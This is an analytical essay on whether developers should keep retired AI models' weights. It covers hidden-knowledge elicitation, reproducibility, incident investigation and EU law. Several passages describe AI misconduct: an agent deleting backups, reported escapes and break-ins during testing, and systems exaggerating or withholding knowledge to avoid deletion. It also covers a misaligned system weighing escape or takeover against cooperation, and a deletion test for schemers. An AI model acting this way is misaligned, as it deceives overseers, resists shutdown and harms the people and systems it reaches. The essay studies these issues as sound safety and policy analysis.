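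Getting a model to report what it represents internally is the problem of "eliciting latent knowledge", which Paul Christiano and colleagues set out in 2021. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) restates their central distinction, between a "direct translator" and a "human simulator". Suppose a model trained on factory data has internal features that track whether a batch of medicine is contaminated. Engineers train it to answer questions about contamination by rewarding answers that match inspectors' findings. A direct translator reports what the internal features represent, while a human simulator predicts what an inspector would conclude from the available evidence. The two give the same answers whenever the inspectors are right, so training on cases the inspectors can judge correctly does not show which one the engineers have built.

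A human simulator answers questions as human inspectors would, while a direct translator reports what the model knows. Their answers differ when the inspectors would be wrong, which is when people could learn something from the model. If the company has archived a human simulator, its answers will only repeat what people would have concluded anyway, even if the weights contain better information.

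One approach looks for knowledge in a model's internals without using human answers. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites 2022 work by Collin Burns and colleagues, who found directions in a model's internal activity that carry information about truth, without telling the method which statements were true. *Unsupervised methods for concept discovery in AlphaZero*, a forum post, connects the chess study to this line of research and reports Burns's argument that such methods should still work on systems that surpass humans. The chess result is encouraging, but the researchers could build on AlphaZero's search, which ranked good and bad continuations, and no such ranking comes with a language model's beliefs about geology.

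Knowledge is harder still to extract when a model conceals it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One model gave hints about a secret word, another followed a coded instruction, and a third tailored its advice to the user's gender. A smaller model then tried to guess each secret using various techniques. The most effective techniques supplied the start of a text and let the trained model continue it. They succeeded more than 90% of the time for the coded instruction and the user's gender, but did poorly on the secret word, which training had strongly suppressed.

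Techniques that read the model's internal activity also helped, though less. A model can refuse a direct question without activating the secret, which leaves little in its activity to read. Anyone searching an archived model would face the same difficulty, because knowledge stored in the weights may be detectable only when the right input activates it.

Newer tools make this kind of reading more convenient. *Activation Oracles* (2025) introduces language models that answer plain-language questions about another model's internal activity. These oracles recovered facts about fictional people that researchers had added through extra training, although that knowledge seemed brittle. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) reports that a simple lookup method with no training of its own achieves most of an oracle's performance on secret words, while sparse autoencoders do much worse. *When Activation Oracles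 Learn Not to Read* (2026) finds that training an oracle on activity from secret-keeping models can leave it unable to detect particular concepts, so an oracle's failure to find something is weak evidence that it is not there.

*MechELK* (2026) claims to identify latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where a model's answer is wrong or evasive, but this figure needs independent confirmation. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tests elicitation under more realistic conditions, using models that already censor some answers instead of models given secrets for the experiment.

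In most of these tests the researchers knew the answer, so they could score the methods. Cywiński and colleagues also told the guessing model what kind of secret to look for. Someone who opens an archived model in 2035 may have no such clue and no way to tell when the search is complete. Extraction is much more plausible if that person has a specific question.

The tools will probably improve, which is a reason to keep the weights. Suppose better tools raise the chance of successful extraction from 46% to 70%. The chance that the old system holds usable knowledge then rises from about 10% to about 15%, and the value of perfect information rises from 8 to about 12.

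### A decision that is still open

A model can have a lot of hidden knowledge that is worth very little. The 40% gap in *Inside-Out* concerns factual questions whose answers people can already look up, so it does not show that models are 40% more valuable than people realised. A feature that predicts kidney disease is valuable if a doctor would use it to order a test or start treatment earlier, but not if every patient with that feature already gets the test.

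The system's knowledge must also stay useful. A model may have learned a lot about the faults of a software library, but that knowledge is useless once everyone has stopped using the library. This is less of a problem when a system is preserved for future analysis, because the person reviving it usually has a decision in mind.

### How much is available elsewhere

Let r be the replaceability of the old system's knowledge, the share of the 100 that the company could get from another source if the system were gone. For simplicity, suppose the other source is free. Studying the system then adds only 100(1 − r) and still costs 20, so

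> value of perfect information = 0.1 × max(100(1 − r) − 20, 0)

The break-even risks below use the same storage cost of 1 and the same theft loss of 1,000 as before.

| Share available elsewhere | Value of perfect information | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 0.7% |
| 25% | 5.5 | 0.45% |
| 50% | 3 | 0.2% |
| 70% | 1 | 0% |
| 80% or more | 0 | None; storage alone makes keeping a loss |

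Replacing half the knowledge removes more than half the value, because studying the system still costs the same. Uncertainty about r can raise the value. If r is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the company will find out which before it pays for the study, the information is worth 4 (the average of 8 and 0), compared with 3 if r is 0.5.

The training data are the most obvious alternative source. Holland and colleagues' findings are more credible because they reappeared in data from several sites, but that also means someone could have found them in those data without the model. The model shows where to look, which may save years of searching. It matters more if the data are gone, perhaps because a licence expired or a privacy rule required their destruction. The weights may then hold the only remaining trace of the data, though the privacy rule may apply to the weights too.

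A developer can also train a replacement, which doesn't need identical weights as long as it learns the same things. AlphaZero would be fairly easy to replace this way because it generated its own training games from the rules of chess. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the chess study, mentions Lc0, an open-source re-implementation of AlphaZero. AlphaZero's ideas were new to grandmasters, but another program trained the same way might well come up with many of them. So knowledge can have a high r even if no human has it.

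While an old model still exists, a developer can transfer knowledge from it through distillation, which means training a new model on the old one's outputs. In the chess study, the student network made 50 training passes over a small set of positions and reached a level that had taken AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 training iterations of self-play. Transfer can thus take very little training once somebody knows what to teach. But the new model generally learns from the examples its developer selects, and it could easily miss rare knowledge that none of them calls on, which is the kind the preservation argument most depends on.

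### What an old general-purpose model could still add

For future analysis, the main competitor is a newer model. In 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI calculated how long each leading model had ranked first on its capabilities index, which combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026 the lead changed 17 times, and the median leader lasted about seven weeks.

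Some of these changes were tiny, because Epoch AI counted any increase in the score as a change of leader. Others were between models from the same company, as when OpenAI's o1 overtook its o1-mini. Several leads would last moderately longer if only statistically significant changes counted. A user without access to the newest commercial model would not have to wait long for one of similar ability. GPT-5 took the lead in August 2025 with a score of 150.0. In June 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download, and it scored 152.7. The uncertainty ranges overlap, but a freely available model had at least roughly caught up within ten months.

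If the only reason to keep a general-purpose model is that it might analyse some future question well, r is probably close to 1 within a year or two. Even as a second opinion, an old model's answer may add nothing to a newer model's. Suppose the new model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 95% of the time, the old one 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 23% of questions, and the new model is right in 83% of those cases. Anyone choosing between the two answers should always follow the new model, so the old model's opinion has no value for that choice.

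The old model gains some value if the user can pay an expert to check the disagreements. For every 100 questions, the expert would check 23 and catch four of the new model's five errors. But a second new model with 95% accuracy would do better, catching nearly all five with fewer than ten checks. Real models trained on similar text tend to share mistakes, which weakens both methods. The old model is the better checker only if it shares far fewer of the new model's mistakes than other current models do.

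An old model's ignorance of later events may be more useful than its opinions. A model whose training data end in 2023 has not read about the elections of 2024, so researchers can use it to test a forecasting method on those elections. A newer model may simply remember the results. They could train a fresh model on old text, but that costs far more than keeping a file, and web pages edited since 2023 could give away the outcomes. An old model may also retain obscure facts that its successors lost when the developer changed the training data, and a general index would barely register the loss. (Its value as an object of study is a separate matter, which does not depend on its being good at anything.)

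### Experience that nobody can repeat

The case is very different for a system that has learned from events that will not happen again. An example would be a system that controlled an experimental reactor for two years, adjusting its own weights as it worked, before the operator dismantled the reactor. A newer model may be far more capable, but it has never run that reactor. If nobody kept the sensor recordings, r may be close to 0. With the figures in the worked example, the information would then be worth 8, while the same amount of knowledge would be worth nothing if r were above 80%.

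The argument depends heavily on where the experience is stored. If it is in an agent's notes and logs, a newer model can read them, so the operator has less reason to preserve the weights. The weights are the only copy when the system learns by changing them and nobody records what it learned. That knowledge is likely to be difficult to extract, because it exists only as altered numbers in a network.

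Unique knowledge can also be less relevant. Knowing how to run one dismantled reactor is worth little unless someone is operating or planning a similar one. The case for preservation is strongest if the system went through something rare that could happen again, such as a near-accident in a design still in service. Even then, the operator can raise r before shutdown by saving the sensor data and having engineers question the system about the incident. Once the engineers have tested its answers and written down what they can confirm, that knowledge no longer depends on the weights.

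## What people can learn by studying a stored system

A stored system can be worth studying even if people don't need its answers. Researchers may want to bring back an old language model, for instance, to find out why it gave poor medical advice. Newer models soon replace an old one for doing analysis, but studying them is a poor substitute for studying the old model itself. Testing a model from 2026 cannot show whether a particular model from 2024 gave worse advice about older patients.

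### Repeating earlier research

Scientists check a result by repeating the work behind it, and if that work used a language model, they usually need the same model. Blankvoort's *The benefits of open-source AI* describes how this became a problem with Codex, a code-writing model that OpenAI released in August 2021. Nearly a hundred papers had used Codex by March 2023, when OpenAI announced that it would discontinue the model. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models* criticised the short notice, because software companies usually give months or years of warning.

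Johnson and Obradovich made an early proposal for dealing with the problem in *New methods for deprecating artificial intelligence systems will preserve history* (*Nature Communications*, 2024). They accepted that developers have a reasonable interest in restricting access to outdated models, but asked developers and policymakers to balance it against the value of historical preservation and of research across versions. According to a summary on vale.rocks, they suggested that the law could protect developers from penalties for keeping old models available, and that developers could bring back a model on request, with users paying for access and monitoring. They also suggested that a public body or another company could host many old models together to reduce the cost, or that developers could release the weights.

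vale.rocks finds these ideas reasonable but unrealistic. Developers gain little from making old models available and risk embarrassment, a paid service would shut out people without money, and a company could still turn away a journalist working on an exposé. The objection about money seems weaker than the one about refusal. At the rental price that Hyperstack quotes for a very large model, a ten-hour session costs $640, which many research groups could afford. But if the developer chooses who may examine a model, it can turn away the people most likely to find something wrong with it.

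*Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) measured how common the problem is in medicine. The researchers collected abstracts from PubMed, an index of biomedical research, for papers published since January 2022. They used a version of GPT-4o to pick out those that applied a named language model to a biomedical task. Two people checked 50 of GPT-4o's readings and put its accuracy at 96.2%. The researchers looked up retirement dates for the 50 most-used models and counted each use of a model in a paper separately, which gave 8,931 mentions in 5,242 papers.

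In 3,715 of those mentions (41.6%), the developer had already retired the model when the paper came out or was due to retire it within 730 days. The typical gap between publication and retirement was about a year and a half. Models with public weights have no retirement date, so all these cases involve commercial models. These 3,715 mentions make up about 54% of the 6,936 mentions of commercial models available through an API.

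| Model | Papers | Retirement date, as of July 2026 | Average days from publication to retirement | Papers published after retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2,466 | 23 October 2026 | 660 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1,256 | 23 October 2026 | 708 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 172 | 28 October 2025 | 98 | 57 |
| GPT-5 | 170 | 11 December 2026 | 345 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 101 | 24 September 2025 | 58 | 43 |
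| Claude Opus 3 | 70 | 5 January 2026 | 255 | 9 |

The 41.6% figure leaves out some studies that nobody can repeat. It includes none of the 1,302 GPT-4o papers, because that model had no retirement date when the researchers checked. It also excludes papers that named only "ChatGPT" or "Claude", so readers don't know which model they would need. And a provider can change a model without announcing it, so a model that is still on sale may no longer behave as it did in the study.

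Wolfrath and colleagues did not try to replicate any of the papers, and many are probably not worth replicating. If a paper found that GPT-3.5 did badly on a medical exam, checking that result would not change any decision, because hardly anyone would now choose that model for medical work. Replication is valuable when doctors or regulators will act on the result. For clinical guidelines and regulatory submissions, Wolfrath and colleagues recommend using models with public weights and archiving those weights alongside the paper.

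The weights are also not enough to repeat a study. *Designing reproducible large-language-model-assisted scientific analyses* separates analyses in which a model only helped write the code from those in which it processed the data itself. When the model only helped write the code, the code is usually enough to repeat the analysis without the model. When the model processed the data, researchers should also archive the instructions they gave it, the records of each request and the intermediate outputs.

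Researchers need old models for comparisons as well as replications. Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation* gives the example of studies that measure how fast AI capabilities are improving. Suppose a researcher designs a better test of deception in 2028. If the models of 2024 to 2027 still run, she can draw a four-year trend straight away. Otherwise her trend starts in 2028, and she must wait four years for one as long. A commenter on Vale's LessWrong copy of the vale.rocks essay added that many theories of why AI systems become misaligned make predictions about how models should differ. Researchers can test those predictions only if they have several models to compare.

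### Archives that outsiders cannot use

The 41.6% figure measures lost access, so it would be just as high if every developer had kept perfect copies of every model. A researcher at a hospital can't use a file in OpenAI's or Google's archive.

People who object to retirement itself argue that much of the loss occurs even if the model is archived. When a developer withdraws a model, its users move to other models, and the working habits and communities that grew up around it break up. Restarting the model years later does not restore them. These critics also argue that a company that can bring a model back may never do so. Even if it does, they say, its staff will not ask every question outsiders would have asked, because competition leaves them little time for old models and some of the answers could hurt the company.

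Much of what those users lose is not information, but some is, such as how thousands of people came to rely on a model, which nobody can learn from the weights. For the value of information, the bigger problem is that the right people may never get to use the archive. In the worked example, a perfect test of the old system was worth 8. If there is only a 25% chance that the company will ever let anyone run that test, the archive is worth 2, and storage still costs 1. The critics are right that most of the value can disappear without anyone deleting a file. But the company can still change its access policy later, as long as it hasn't destroyed the model.

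Anthropic's treatment of Claude Opus 3 partly addresses the problem of replicating research after a model is retired. Anthropic kept the model in its app for paying subscribers and offered API access on request, which it said it intended to grant liberally. The API is more useful for replication because it lets researchers control the instructions and settings. A researcher who wanted to repeat a study from one of the 70 biomedical papers that used Opus 3 could apply and, if granted access, send the same prompts again.

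Anthropic's arrangement for Opus 3 covers only that model, so it doesn't help with the 172 papers that used Claude Sonnet 3.5. Outsiders can question Opus 3 but can't examine its internals. Anthropic chose it partly because many users loved it and it was interesting to study. But a model that users disliked, or one with an odd fault, might teach researchers more, and fewer people would ask for its return.

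### Finding out why a system misbehaved

Suppose an AI agent that maintains a hospital's computers deletes the backups. The logs contain the commands it sent, the messages it received and perhaps some text in which it planned its next steps. They show what happened, but the hospital's staff also want to know whether the agent would do it again and what would prevent that.

Investigators who have the weights can put the agent back in the same situation, with the same instructions and files, and run it 200 times. Suppose it deletes the backups in 24 of those runs. They can then change one thing at a time. If they remove an instruction to free up disk space by midnight and the count falls to 1, that instruction was probably a large part of the cause. If the count stays near 24, they look for another cause. They can't run these tests with logs alone, because logs record only the situations that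 arose.

Investigators may need to run a system many times to see a rare fault. If a fault occurs in 1% of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which reaches 95% at about 300 runs. An investigator who stopped after 20 runs would most likely not see the fault and might wrongly conclude that the first case was a one-off.

With the weights, investigators can also record the model's internal activity in runs where it deletes the backups, compare it with runs where it doesn't, and alter that activity to see whether the behaviour changes. If the developer has kept versions from earlier in training, investigators can find out when the fault first appeared. The tools for reading a model's internals have the same weaknesses here as in the search for hidden knowledge, but investigators have a specific event to explain, so they know what to look for.

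Ku and Siddiqui (2026), in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, examine whether a replacement model could stand in for a retired one. They use data in which four models each approved or declined the same 50 cases, three times over. For one of the models, the hosting company Groq recommended a replacement to its customers. The replacement gave the opposite decision in 19 of the 50 cases (38%), and in nearly all of those it declined what the older model had approved.

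The comparison is imperfect because Ku and Siddiqui made it after the data existed, the two models ran with different settings, and with only 50 cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 52%. Even 26% would be too high for an investigator who needed to know what the original model would have decided.

The same data show that rerunning a model recovers its decisions better than its explanations. Siddiqui set the models to choose their most probable words, which removes most of the randomness. In each of two model families, the decision still varied between repetitions in 2 of 100 combinations of model and case. The exact wording of the stated reasons varied in 40 of 100 in one family and 24 of 100 in the other. Different wording can express the same reason, so these figures probably overstate how often the reasons changed. Still, an investigator who finds an explanation in a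 log should not assume that the model would give it again.

Incidents that involve other computers are harder to repeat. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes two from that summer. In one, an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and, looking for test answers, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the other, which Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, three Claude models breached real organisations during security tests because a configuration mistake had left supposedly isolated environments connected to the internet.

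With the OpenAI model's weights and a good replica of the environment, investigators could test the explanation that it broke out to look for answers. They could leave the answers where it would easily find them and see whether it still broke out. Without the replica, the weights would be much less useful, since the model was reacting to machines and messages that no longer exist in the same form.

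Public statements about whether the companies have kept these models are hard to find. Anthropic's preservation commitment covers its three models only if it released them or put them to significant use, and OpenAI has no known equivalent commitment. Both companies have good reasons to keep the evidence, but outside investigators have no assurance that it will still exist when they ask for it. A model that has broken into other people's computers is also more dangerous to store than most.

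### What European law requires after an incident

*Article 73* of the EU's AI Act requires a company that sells a "high-risk" AI system in the EU to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, or sooner if someone has died or the harm is widespread. The company must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before any investigation that would alter the system in a way that might affect a later evaluation of the causes.

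This falls well short of a duty to preserve the system, because the company has to inform the authorities but does not need their permission. The wording also applies to investigations that alter the system, and it leaves open what happens if a company replaces or deletes the system as its corrective action. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* describes a broader reading in the Commission's draft guidance. On that reading, a company may not alter the system during the investigation without telling the authorities if the change could affect later analysis, as deleting the only copy certainly would.

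It is unclear when the rule takes effect. An annotated online copy of *Article 73* gives a starting date of 2 August 2026. An amending law has since postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) ties the December 2027 date to the obligations in Chapter III of the Act. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so it may already be formally in force. But Chapter III also contains the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so Article 73 may have little practical effect before the end of 2027.

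Ku and Siddiqui point out that the Act's record-keeping rules do not require companies to keep a high-risk system's model in working order. Article 18 requires them to keep certain documents about the system for ten years, and Article 19 requires them to keep its automatic logs for at least six months. An investigator in the eighth year could therefore have a complete technical file for a system that nobody can run.

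General-purpose models such as GPT and Claude come under other parts of the Act unless someone builds them into a high-risk system. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable under the Act but that similar incidents in the future may not be. The EU's AI Office, which oversees these models, has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that if a developer's documents are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model itself, which is possible only if the developer still has the model.

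Regulators can stop a dangerous system from running without ordering its deletion. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that the larger risk for companies is probably an order to stop using a system until they can prove it complies with the law. A company could obey such an order and keep the weights in storage, and it would need the weights to prove compliance.

### Whether the system had interests that mattered

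People may also want to know later whether an AI system had experiences or preferences that deserved moral consideration. Nobody can settle this today. If the science improves, researchers could examine a stored system with better methods, and people could treat it and its successors better as a result.

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman suggest that developers of the most advanced AI systems permanently store enough information to reconstruct the systems, so that people could one day revive them and improve their existence. They present all their propositions as tentative.

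Ideally, they would have developers store the complete state of every running copy at every step, but they think this is probably too expensive. They would prefer developers at least to save the full state of each copy when it stops. If that costs too much, they want developers to save whatever would let someone recreate the final state exactly, such as the trained model, its training data, the random numbers it used and everything users typed. Failing that, they want developers to save as much as possible, so that someone could make a very close replica.

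For today's language models, the weights and the saved text are enough to recreate the final state. The random numbers used to choose each word aren't needed, because the text already records the words chosen. The saved text would have to include any reasoning the model wrote out of the user's sight. Small differences in how chips do arithmetic could also make the reconstruction slightly inexact, and it is unclear whether that matters morally.

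Bostrom and Shulman suggest it may be reasonable to spend about 0.1% of the cost of running the AI on such storage. At Hyperstack's rate, running one copy of Kimi K3 for a year costs about $560,000, so 0.1% would be $560. Archiving its weights would use about $19, and the remaining $541 would keep about 45 terabytes for a year at AWS's archive price. If the model read and wrote 10,000 words a second all year, at six bytes a word, it would produce about 1.9 terabytes of text, which would cost about $22 a year to keep. After ten years, keeping all the accumulated text would cost about $225 a year, still well within the budget.

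Privacy is a bigger obstacle than cost. Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), a list of research proposals on digital minds, takes up Bostrom and Shulman's suggestion and asks when permanent storage would be compatible with users' privacy. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and many would object to a company keeping those conversations for good. A developer could keep the weights and delete the conversations, which would preserve the model but not the individual copies that had talked to people. If moral status belongs to the copies, deleting the conversations would lose most of what the proposal is meant to save.

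### The value of answering a moral question

The reasoning about archived knowledge also applies to moral questions. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an old system had interests that mattered. Reviving it and giving it a good existence would take resources worth 10, and the benefit would be worth 100 if it had such interests and nothing otherwise. Without more information, the expected value of revival is 0.05 × 100 − 10 = −5, so the developer would not revive the system. If the developer could first learn reliably whether the system had such interests, the developer would revive it only if the answer was yes, so the answer would have an expected value of 0.05 × (100 − 10) = 4.5.

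These figures put moral value and money on the same scale, which many people would resist, and the 5% is only an illustration. But someone who rejects the scale can still accept that deleting a system and later learning that it mattered would be worse than having kept it. Bostrom and Shulman think AI systems may be owed compensation for restrictions imposed on them for safety. If developers keep copies, they can maintain the restrictions now and compensate the systems once it is safe.

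If researchers in 2040 learn from other models what makes a system conscious, they may be able to judge whether a stored system is conscious from its design documents alone. Much of the information about whether systems of a certain kind have interests may therefore be replaceable. It is harder to learn what a particular system wanted without studying that system. Also, only a stored system can benefit from what researchers learn, which is a reason to keep it even if studying it would teach nobody anything.

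Forethought lists several ways to find out what a model wants, all of which require running the model. Researchers could make it an offer that it has reason to believe and see what it chooses. They could train it to report accurately on internal states that they can check, then ask about states they can't. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggested asking a model to think about baseball for yes and soccer for no while researchers watch its internal activity. Consistent answers would be interesting because ordinary training had not directly shaped this way of communicating. Interviews by the developer provide weaker evidence. Anthropic warns that a model's answers in a retirement interview can depend on the context and on whether the model trusts the company.

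These experiments may be morally objectionable. Good's theorem assumes that gathering information has no drawbacks, but a system with interests might object to being run for tests. Bostrom and Shulman hold that if an AI can give informed consent, nobody should put it to work without that consent. Examining the weights without running them avoids most of this problem, but would probably reveal less.

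Research may also be unable to answer the question. Bostrom and Shulman note that people disagree about what makes a system conscious and what gives it moral status. Two philosophers could agree on every fact about a model's internals and still disagree about whether it can suffer. If no possible finding would change what either of them thinks people should do, the value of the information is zero, however long the weights are kept. But Bostrom and Shulman think it is easier to establish that a system has goals than that it feels anything, and Forethought concentrates on preferences partly for that reason.

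A test has value only if someone runs it. If there is a 10% chance that anyone will ever examine the old system, the value of 4.5 falls to 0.45. Developers could improve those odds now. Forethought suggests that they commit in advance to particular experiments on AI preferences and sentience, and specify how the results would change their treatment of AI systems.

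## Whether to believe a system that says it is worth keeping

A company deciding whether to spend $20 million studying an old AI system could ask the system whether it knows anything useful. But a system that prefers to survive has a reason to say yes even if it doesn't. Even without feelings, a system might act to preserve itself because it cannot finish a task once it is gone, or because it imitates how people write about death.

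### Claims that nobody can check

Economists call a claim "cheap talk" if the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener cannot check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much a speaker can convey to a listener when the two want different things.

In the worked example, there is a 10% chance that the old system has useful knowledge. Suppose it prefers to survive either way, so it would claim to have useful knowledge whether or not it did. By Bayes's theorem, the chance that it has the knowledge, given the claim, is

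> (0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1) = 10%

The company's estimate has not moved, so the claim is worth nothing to it.

The claim would be informative if ignorant systems usually admitted their ignorance. If only one in ten of them claimed to have knowledge, a claim would raise the estimate to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.09), or about 53%. Studying the system is worthwhile above 20%, so the company would study it. But then every ignorant system could save itself by making the claim, and once they all did so, the estimate would fall back to 10%. Wolitzky's *Lecture 4* (2024), a set of MIT course slides on cheap talk, gives the general result that if the speaker always wants the same one of two actions, no equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour that nobody gains by departing from) is informative.

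A company can learn something from what a system says about its own value if their interests partly agree. Suppose a system merits anywhere from 0 to 100 hours of study, with every figure equally likely, and it wants 10 hours more than it merits. The company can't trust an exact figure, because the system would add 10. But the system can credibly say whether it merits more or less than 30 hours. The company would then give it 65 hours or 15, the midpoints of the two ranges. A system that merits exactly 30 wants 40, which is equally far from both, so it has no preference. Systems that merit less prefer 15, and those that merit more prefer 65, so all of them tell the truth. If the system wanted 25 or more extra hours, the company could learn nothing from what it said.

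Even a system that only wants to survive may be able to say what it knows best. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. Each good's value to the buyer is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and so is the value of buying nothing. If the seller says which good is better, the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3. An old system could likewise say that it knows more about reactors than about geology, since lying about this would not make the company more likely to keep it. But telling the truth would not help it either, so a slight preference for talking about geology could lead it to give the wrong answer.

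### Claims that a system can prove

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each analysed speakers who can withhold information but cannot lie, because the listener can verify whatever they disclose. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats this case and cheap talk as the two ends of a range.

Suppose the old system claims to have found a pattern that predicts kidney failure. The company can show it ten pairs of patient records that the system has never seen and ask which patient in each pair later developed kidney failure. A system that guessed would get all ten right about once in 1,000 attempts. If a system that had found the pattern would always answer correctly, ten correct answers would raise the company's estimate of the probability that the claim is true from 10% to 99%. Any system that could pass would benefit from taking the test, so a refusal would suggest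 that the system had not found the pattern.

The same thing happens when systems differ in how much they know. Suppose a system's knowledge is equally likely to be worth 90, 60, 30 or 0. If every system stayed silent, the company would value each at the average, 45. A system worth 90 does better by proving it. The remaining systems then average 30, so a system worth 60 gains by proving its value too. That leaves an average of 15, so a system worth 30 also proves its value, and only systems worth 0 stay silent.

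Economists call this unravelling, and it is often incomplete. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) notes that companies withhold some information investors would want, and that politicians sometimes keep their tax returns private despite the suspicion this causes. One explanation is that someone who stays silent may have nothing conclusive to show. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose product tests are occasionally inconclusive. Buyers therefore cannot treat silence as proof of a bad product, so a seller with a bad product keeps quiet.

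Work on eliciting latent knowledge suggests that an AI system may be unable to report something its weights contain. If only half of the systems with useful knowledge can prove they have it, silence lowers the company's estimate that a system has such knowledge from 10% to about 5%, whereas it would fall to 0 if all of them could. A perfect test of a silent system is then worth about 4.2, down from 8, so the company has less reason to keep the system but still has some.

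### Why a system might hold back what it knows

The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that information is hard to sell. A buyer cannot judge its worth until she has seen it, and by then she no longer needs to pay. This is known as Arrow's paradox.

A system that people keep only for its knowledge can prolong its survival by withholding some of it. Suppose it has ten findings worth 10 each, and keeping it costs a company 6 a year, including the risk. If it reports all ten at once, the company gains 100 and then saves 6 a year by deleting it. If it reports one a year, the company will keep it for about ten years, because the next finding is always worth more than the year's cost. The company could threaten to delete it unless it reports everything, but carrying out the threat would destroy any findings it had not yet reported. When the system runs out of findings, it can still hint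 that it has more.

The kidney test solves part of the problem, because correct predictions prove that a system knows something without revealing the rule it used to make them. But the company will eventually want the rule, and the system still has the same reason to withhold it.

A promise to preserve the system can remove that reason:

| The company's policy | If the system tells everything | If the system holds back |
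|---|---|---|
| Keep it only for what it has not yet said | Deleted | Kept |
| Keep it whatever it says | Kept | Kept |
| Keep it only if it tells everything | Kept | Deleted, if the company notices |

If the company will keep the system regardless of what it says, the system gains nothing by withholding information or exaggerating what it knows, so its claims about its own knowledge become more believable. But it also has no positive reason to be candid, so its candor depends largely on whether training has made it honest.

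If a company promises to preserve a system only if it discloses everything it knows, the system has a reason to do so, but the company must be able to tell when it has. Otherwise, the company might delete an honest system that had little to say because it assumed the system was withholding information.

The system must also believe the promise. Because storage is cheap, the company has little to gain by breaking its word, but it would be much more tempted to do so if the system turned out to be dangerous. Anthropic's promise to preserve models does not depend on what a model discloses, so a Claude model that believed the promise would not need to claim secret knowledge to stay in the archive. It might still exaggerate if it wanted to keep running, which Anthropic has not promised.

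### Preservation as a reward for cooperation

A promise of preservation might also persuade a hostile system to reveal its aims. MakoYass's *Do not delete your misaligned AGI*, a forum post, considers an artificial general intelligence (a system with broadly human-level abilities) whose aims conflict with its developer's. The system can try to escape and risk being caught, or it can help researchers develop ways of checking what AI systems are doing, which will eventually expose it. It has no reason to help if developers delete every such system they find, but if they keep a copy, they can decide later how much its help was worth and reward it.

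The offer would appeal only to certain systems. Suppose a system values a safe, permanent server at 90 and control of the world at 100. An escape attempt has a 20% chance of giving it control, and failure means deletion, so trying is worth 20. If people would delete it anyway, cooperating is worth 0, so it tries to escape. If it instead sees a 50% chance that they will give it the server, cooperating is worth 45, and it cooperates. A system that valued the server at only 1 would still try to escape.

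MakoYass calls an agent "concave" if it can get most of what it wants from a small amount of resources and protection. One example is a system that cares only about the people its sensors show it, and would be content with false images of happy people. Another is a system that wants to maximize a reward signal that has an upper limit. Its developers could let it set the signal to that limit and leave its computers on. An archived copy is useful to the agent only if it is also what MakoYass calls a "patternist", meaning that it doesn't mind if people freeze it, store it as data and restart it somewhere else.

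MakoYass thinks the policy will probably never matter. It would help only if early misaligned systems are concave and patternist, developers can catch some escape attempts but not all, and nobody has a reliable way to detect misalignment directly. MakoYass gives no probabilities for these conditions, but if each had a 30% chance and they were independent, the chance of all four holding would be less than 1%. MakoYass favours the policy anyway, because it costs almost nothing and would leave future generations some interesting historical artefacts.

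Commenters on the post dispute that keeping a stored copy has almost no downside. One points out that it makes escape easier. The system could build a second AI that takes over and then releases the original, which is possible only if the original is still stored. The post recommends that archive servers be unable to send large amounts of data over the network, but this would not stop an AI that already controlled the building.

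Other commenters question who would provide the reward. One suggests that stored systems would want humanity to survive, since only people could revive them, but would gladly help a hostile AI that credibly promised to revive them. A system might also cooperate with whichever AI it expected to be in charge later. These objections are serious for a system capable of helping in a takeover. The post's reasoning is more convincing for weaker systems, though there is also less to gain from their cooperation.

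### Using deletion as a test

One commenter on MakoYass's post wondered about doing the opposite and deleting most systems soon after training, which might lead a deceptive one to show its real aims while it still could. Guive Assadi's *Testing for Scheming with Model Deletion* develops this into an experiment and credits the idea to a short post by Matthew Barnett.

The experiment is meant to detect "schemers", models that manipulate their own training to gain power later for aims their developers never intended. Asking a model whether it is a schemer is useless, since both schemers and honest models will say no. Watching its behaviour is not much better, because a schemer can behave well until it is powerful enough to stop doing so. Assadi proposes to remove the option of waiting. Experimenters would train a model in a secure data centre and tell it that they will soon delete its weights,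 and they would have to intend to do it. The model could try to escape, confess and agree to be studied in return for a later reward, or accept deletion.

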